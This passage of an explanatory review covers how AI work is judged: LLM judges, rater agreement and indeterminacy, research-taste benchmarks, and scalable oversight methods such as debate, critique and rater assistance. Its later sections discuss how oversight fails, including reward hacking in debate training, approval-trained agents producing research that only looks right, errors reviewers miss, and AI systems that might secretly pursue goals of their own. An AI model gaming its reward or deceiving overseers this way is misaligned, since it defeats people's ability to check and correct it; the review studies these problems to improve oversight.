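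Passing the test means less when people barely agree with each other. For the generated videos, human alpha was 0.04, so the margin was 0.096 and a mixed panel could pass with an alpha below zero. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, which rules out most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs. The test also cannot detect a mistake that the people and the model share.

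#### Items with several defensible ratings

An LLM judge can also disagree with human raters about an item even when both would accept the same set of ratings for it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a single rater would accept more than one rating. For example, a comment might be toxic under one reading of the instructions and harmless under another. Most rating forms allow only one choice, and people and models may choose differently.

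Suppose 30 of 100 comments could reasonably be called either toxic or harmless, and human raters and judge A recognise the same 30. Forced to choose, the raters call them harmless and judge A calls them toxic. They agree on the other 70, so measured agreement is 70%. Judge B gets ten of the clear comments wrong but, like the raters, happens to call the unclear ones harmless. It scores 90%, so a developer would choose it over judge A, even though judge A's understanding of the comments was identical to the raters'.

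Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to mark every rating they consider reasonable. They prove that a form that makes raters pick one option (a forced choice) can show how often raters find several answers reasonable only if it has an option for each possible combination, such as a "maybe" that raters must use whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 8 commercial models as judges, selecting a judge using forced-choice ratings sometimes resulted in one that performed up to 30% worse than the best available. In a toxicity task, the judge that ranked seventh out of eight by forced choice ranked first when raters could give several answers.

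Marking all reasonable answers takes each rater a little more time, and somebody must still decide what to do with the unclear items. A children's website might remove every comment that anyone could reasonably call toxic, while a political forum might keep them. With forced-choice ratings, that decision depends on the habits of individual raters.

### Models as judges of research

Baig and colleagues also tested models on their 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, only narrowly above chance, but it scored only 48% when it used little reasoning. The other 18 models all scored within the range that guessing could produce, the lowest at about 41%.

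Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on this test of judging research proposals. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too wide to rank the models reliably.

Part of the difficulty is the criterion. The researchers and the models had the same instructions to ignore how well a proposal answered the research question, but the models often judged by it anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall 60% comes from the same runs, it was right on about 23% of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

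How Baig and colleagues produced the proposals may also have lowered the models' performance. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, then graded them and kept the best of every four. Further automatic selection cut the number to three. Before the test began, these steps had removed most of the proposals with faults that a model could easily see. Models might do better on an unfiltered mixture.

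*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses experimental results in place of expert opinion. The model under test designs a series of machine-learning experiments to solve a given problem, a second AI agent carries them out, and the score depends on how well the solution works. The test has eight problems, each with a budget of 40 hours on a single AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to attempt them under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard, which Claude Opus 5.5 beat. The human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the model's attempts cost about a thirtieth as much.

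The two benchmarks test different skills. *TasteVal* gives models a problem and returns a result after each experiment, so a poor first idea can lead to a better second one. In *TASTE*, models judge which of two projects is more worthwhile before anybody has started either. Models may be worse at that, or the preferences of ten researchers may be a poor guide to which projects would succeed. Carrying out a sample of the proposals would help distinguish these possibilities, but it would take far more work than the 90 hours of scoring.

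### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose that a funder wants to rank 60 research proposals and can pay for an hour of expert time per proposal. At the pace of the *TASTE* researchers, a solo score takes six minutes and a score with discussion takes ten. Suppose also that one solo score has a reliability of 0.2, about the same as a grant reviewer's. If real quality has a variance of 1, the error variance is then 4.

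The funder could hire more raters, pay for discussion, or write a checklist with fixed weights for all the proposals, which might take 12 of the 60 hours. The causes of disagreement in *TASTE* give a rough idea of how much the last two would help. Discussion might cut the error by 32% if it removed every misreading, confusion and gap in knowledge, and the checklist might cut it by 21% if it removed every difference in weighting.

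| Use of the money | Raters per proposal | Error variance per rater | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More raters, working alone | 10 | 4.0 | 0.71 |
| Discussion in pairs | 6 | 2.7 | 0.69 |
| Shared checklist | 8 | 3.2 | 0.72 |

The three options are nearly equal in reliability, even with generous assumptions about discussion and the checklist. Because discussion reduces the number of raters from ten to six, it improves reliability only if it cuts each person's error variance by more than 40%. The estimate for discussion also assumes that partners keep their own opinions. If one of each pair adopted the other's view, the funder would have three opinions per proposal instead of six, and reliability would fall to 0.52.

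The checklist is more worthwhile when there are more proposals. With 600 proposals and 600 hours, the same 12 hours of preparation would take 1.2 minutes per proposal, and reliability would reach 0.76. But every rater who uses the checklist inherits its author's mistakes. If the chosen criteria added half a unit of variance unrelated to quality, the scores for the 60 proposals would look more reliable, at 0.79, but quality would account for only 53% of their variance.

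The funder would learn more from a short pilot than from these assumed figures. Raters could score ten proposals alone, then discuss them and note why they had disagreed. Frequent misreading would be a reason to use discussion, and differences in how raters weighted the criteria would be a reason to use a checklist. If they mostly disagreed about which methods would work, as the *TASTE* researchers most often did, the funder should pay for more independent opinions or for a small trial of the disputed method.

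## Scalable oversight on tasks without checkable answers

Adding raters, having them discuss the work and asking narrower questions all rely on people being able to judge the work if they take enough care. In scalable oversight, people use AI to help them supervise AI work that they could not judge well unaided. The main methods are AI critique, debate, decomposition and rater assistance, and developers often combine them.

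### What each method leaves for people to judge

In AI critique, one model writes an answer and another model, or a copy of the first, lists its faults. A person checks the alleged faults and then scores the answer. This helps most with faults that are hard to notice but easy to confirm, such as a missing step in a long proof. The person still has to decide whether each fault is real and how much it matters. Critics that find more real faults also tend to invent more. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that the AI critic CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

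In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend opposite answers. A judge who may know less than either reads the exchange and picks a winner. If it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, training models to win should also train them to be honest. The judge still has to recognise which side's argument withstood rebuttal.

Decomposition splits a question into parts that people can judge more easily, then combines the verdicts. It can also reduce how much a judge has to check in a debate. If a claim rests on ten others, each of those on ten more, and each of those on another ten, there are 1,000 statements at the bottom level. At each level, the opposing debater picks one statement to challenge as false, and the judge checks only the last one picked. This works if the opposing debater can find the flaw and the last statement is simple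 enough to check. When the answer doesn't follow strictly from the parts, someone must also decide how much weight to give each part.

In rater assistance, an AI system gives a person material such as search results, an explanation or a suggested verdict. The person still makes the decision, so they have to judge when to trust the help.

Debate can supply training rewards as well as advice. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, a second criticises it, the first replies, and a judge model decides. This produced less reward hacking (earning high scores without doing the task well) than ordinary training on AI feedback. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees the proposed answer and a critic's argument about it.

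### Debate with human judges

Several early experiments created a gap in knowledge by hiding a text from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used this design. Debates between stronger models led weaker judges to more accurate answers, and making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further. But the gap was artificial, since reading the text would have closed it.

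Debate is less dependable when judges have access to the same information as the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which debate did not consistently beat judges who answered directly. It also cites a study in which debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

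Two later studies tested people who might begin with false beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. For each claim, a participant gave a verdict, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser over three rounds, then gave a second verdict.

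Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. The questions covered little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each person judged only one exchange. In both studies, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

| Study | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
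|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The 16-point gain in the second row is weaker evidence than it looks. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group's initial accuracy was below chance. If everyone in that group had then guessed at random, accuracy would have risen to 50%, producing more than half of the gain. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, so the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points and is not clearly better than guessing.

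Another of the experiments gives better support. After people read a debate on their own, their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, which random guessing would not produce. The rise was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. Discussing the debate in small groups afterward left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.2%.

As in *TASTE*, confident judgments were more reliable. Across both groups, 61.3% of verdicts after debate were right. People gave 28% of these verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and 75.0% of those were right.

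Replacing the human judges with weaker models did not reliably work. Without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels of copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer during discussion than a wrong one, while the reverse was true in panels of different models.

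Factors other than the evidence also influence human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that the style of argument alone could shift people's verdicts on detective stories, whichever side was right.

### An adviser that is usually right

An adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for debate. In Rahman and colleagues' results, people's accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right 75% of the time, they would be right about 72% of the time, slightly more often than after debate. If they always accepted its answer, they would be right 75% of the time.

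Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias* that researchers should test oversight methods against this tougher baseline, in which people see the AI's own best answer. They knew of no public experiment with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten a leading model used this way.

Their own experiment did not beat it either. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their own view, read an answer from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up.

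Participants without the suggestions were right 74% of the time and those with them 73%, while GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. On average, participants who spent 20 minutes on research did no better than if they had simply accepted GPT-4's answers. The suggestions were often poor. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

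Participants also became slightly more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right, so their research was of some use. But someone who weighed evidence correctly would, over enough questions, become less confident in the wrong answers.

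#### A success that may have needed no oversight

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a well-known success from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone. On the factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer, compared with 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages.

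Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so the extra messages need not have done any harm. But the pattern fits a simple strategy in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, while the model is right on 65% of both the questions the person knows and those they don't. The person alone would score 47.5% and the model 65%, but the strategy would score 75.5%. The person would not have evaluated any of the model's arguments, and would miss every mistake it made on questions they didn't know.

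### When help leads to over-reliance

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that a rater given an answer and a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested which kinds of help have this effect. Their raters judged the accuracy of sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models. The full set had 1,918 sentences, with reference labels from high-quality human raters.

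The AI assistant split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

The AI alone was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for majority votes of unassisted raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

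Jain and colleagues then compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance, using separate groups of raters. On the 280 difficult sentences, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored about 86% when the AI was right, compared with 71% for unassisted raters. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters. Overall, the benefit and the harm roughly cancelled out.

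Showing raters only search results and selected quotations worked better. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and was no lower when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). The quotations may have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. A version of debate that showed a case for "accurate" beside a case for "inaccurate" neither helped nor misled raters, and some may have ignored it.

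When people with this evidence handled the difficult sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, better than deferring to the AI. Part of the gain over 89.3% may have come from practice, because the lower figure came from an unassisted group in an earlier round. In a later round, more practised raters without help brought the combined system to 90.3%. By then the quotations made no detectable difference, and showing raters the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence score, lowered accuracy. Developers therefore need to keep testing whether assistance helps as raters improve.

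### Tasks without a hidden answer

All of these experiments used questions with a hidden right answer, because researchers need one to measure accuracy. In her talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind gives this as a reason for choosing fact-checking, where the truth is arguably more objective than a judgment of quality.

A common design is sandwiching, in which the AI knows more than the unassisted judges but less than the experts who supply the answers. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cautions that many datasets in oversight research, such as school-level mathematics problems, arguably don't represent the difficult problems people will need help with.

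The failures in these experiments probably carry over to open-ended tasks more readily than the successes do. If people trust a wrong verdict when they could find the truth online, they are unlikely to be more sceptical when there is nothing to look up. The successes relied on evidence that could settle the question, such as a quotation from a reliable source, and open-ended tasks vary in how much such evidence they offer.

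An AI critic reviewing a research plan could point out a miscalculated budget or an earlier study that had already tried the method, and a human reviewer could confirm either. The critic could also argue that the method will fail, but the reviewer would then have to choose between predictions. The experiments with answer keys are a reasonable guide to criticisms that a reviewer can confirm, but a poor guide to criticisms that depend on predictions.

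Readers can confirm less of a critique when it is about a story. They can check a critic's claim that a character who died on page two speaks on page five, but if the critic calls the ending sentimental, they have to decide whether that is a fault. Rashkin and colleagues' raters agreed only weakly on whether AI advice had found a story's biggest problem, so two people checking such a critique would often reach different conclusions.

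*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the team that ran the 507-person study, tested debate on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, with a language model as the judge. These questions had no right answer, so accuracy could not be measured, but the experiment still exposed faults. When debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage, though speaking order has no bearing on the merits of an opinion. Debaters who could choose a side tended to pick the one that suited the judge's described views over the one they had favoured beforehand.

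The debaters were more persuasive when they defended positions they had already favoured. But when another model compared arguments in pairs, it rated those for the opposite positions as better. Without a right answer, it is unclear which result a developer should want. Such tests can show at most that a verdict doesn't depend on irrelevant things like speaking order, so a verdict that passes them all can still be unwise.

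### Why approval may not show correctness

Bowkis and colleagues imagine AI agents doing most of the research on whether the next, more capable AI is safe, a task on which mistakes could be catastrophic. The research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They argue that this assessment could be wrong even if the agents are not malicious. Humans have difficulty supervising judgments about what an experiment implies for a future system, so their approval does not establish that the research is right, and training on approval teaches agents to produce research that looks right.

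#### Errors that reviewers miss

Training removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are mostly those that reviewers miss. Suppose a batch of AI research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 74 and miss 26. If training on their verdicts removes the same share of each kind, the next batch contains 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones, of which reviewers find about 9 and miss about 17.

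The research has improved and the number of missed errors has fallen, but reviewers now catch only about a third of the errors instead of three quarters. A developer who assumed the old rate still held would infer from the 9 errors found that about 3 had been missed, when the true number is 17. For the number of missed errors to rise, something else must also change. Training might make errors more convincing, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments, or reviewers might have to read more work in less time.

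Bowkis and colleagues expect that pressure because agents can produce research faster than people can read it. They also expect some errors to be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might choose a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested, and a reviewer might not think to check for this. Later, research may rest on arguments that no person can follow.

#### Evidence that fails together

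Combining many results is a separate problem, even when each paper is sound. Suppose that the new system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, the probability that the system is unsafe falls to about 0.1%.

Suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the results would look equally favourable whether the system was safe or unsafe. The probability that the system is unsafe is then about 9%, and ten more papers with the same assumption would not change that. The calculation is easy when the shared assumption is known, but papers by copies of the same model, reviewed by people with similar training, may share assumptions that nobody has listed.

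Decomposition and debate do not remove these problems. Even when a safety assessment is divided into parts, experts may still disagree on questions such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is useful if people judge the parts better than the whole, but consider whether they do an open question. They also argue that no existing method satisfactorily recombines parts whose uncertainties are linked.

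### Is judging easier than producing?

One reply is that people can often recognise good work they could not produce. For example, someone may be able to follow a proof they could never have found. Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that this is true of academic research, including AI safety research.

Judging can be easier than producing and still be unreliable. Grant reviewers spend far less time on a proposal than the applicants did, but they often disagree about which proposals are best. Judging also gets harder as the skill gap between the judge and the AI widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared oversight in four games. At a given skill gap, debate succeeded most often, but every method's success rate fell as the overseen system became stronger.

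In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, gives a narrower and stronger version of the reply. He argues that people only need to build an AI researcher about as good as themselves, whose work they can still read and understand, and which they can trust to continue from there. They would not have to supervise a superintelligence directly. Where the AI researcher's judgment is weak, it could try many ideas, keep the best findings and replicate them. Replication would catch chance results, but copies of one model might repeat the same error of interpretation every time.

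### Learning from tasks that people can check

Another hope is that models trained on checkable work will also do well on work that nobody can check. For example, a model trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests might also be good at designing new ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm this transfer without a way to judge the new tests. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model may also have learned their faults.

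They do not count the quality of models' writing as evidence of transfer, since developers train on human judgments of writing directly. This training plausibly explains the quality, but transfer may also have contributed.

Researchers can measure transfer on tasks with known answers. In weak-to-strong generalisation, they train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and measure how much of the performance gap between the two it recovers. For example, the weak model might be right 60% of the time, and the strong model 90% of the time after training on correct labels but 80% after training on the weak model's labels. The strong model has then recovered 20 of the 30 percentage points, or two thirds of the gap. This calculation requires correct labels, so researchers cannot do it for tasks without checkable answers.

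Leike replies that much safety research is measurable in this way or by automated tests. Anthropic has since reported that AI agents reduced common failures such as deception and sycophancy, and that the agents' methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. Those failures were well defined and had scores to improve. Leike writes that his team made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite working on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the tasks his team had labels for do not benefit from step-by-step reasoning.

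### Fallible judgment in human research

Human science has also advanced through fallible judgment, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Physicists eventually gave up the luminiferous aether, after experiments and a better theory undermined it. This supports relying on imperfect reviewers where mistakes come to light and people can recover from them. If a reviewer approves a weak plan for a small experiment, the mistake usually wastes a few weeks.

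Bowkis and colleagues reply that people may be unable to correct a safety assessment in time, because they might discover the error only after deploying a dangerous system. Even in ordinary science, correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

Joe Carlsmith distinguishes conceptual from experimental research in his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*. The main check on conceptual research is people thinking about it, which he considers comparatively weak. He is more hopeful about experimental research, and suggests that AI agents could do much of the work of testing and improving oversight methods.

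Bowkis and colleagues propose a test in which non-experts would work with AI agents on research problems that other people solved after the agents' training data ended. Researchers would vary how the teams were organised and how they reviewed the work, and measure how well each arrangement reproduced the correct results. This would give researchers a hidden answer to check research judgment against, which most oversight experiments lack. The test would work best on problems with clear results, which may also be the easiest to judge.
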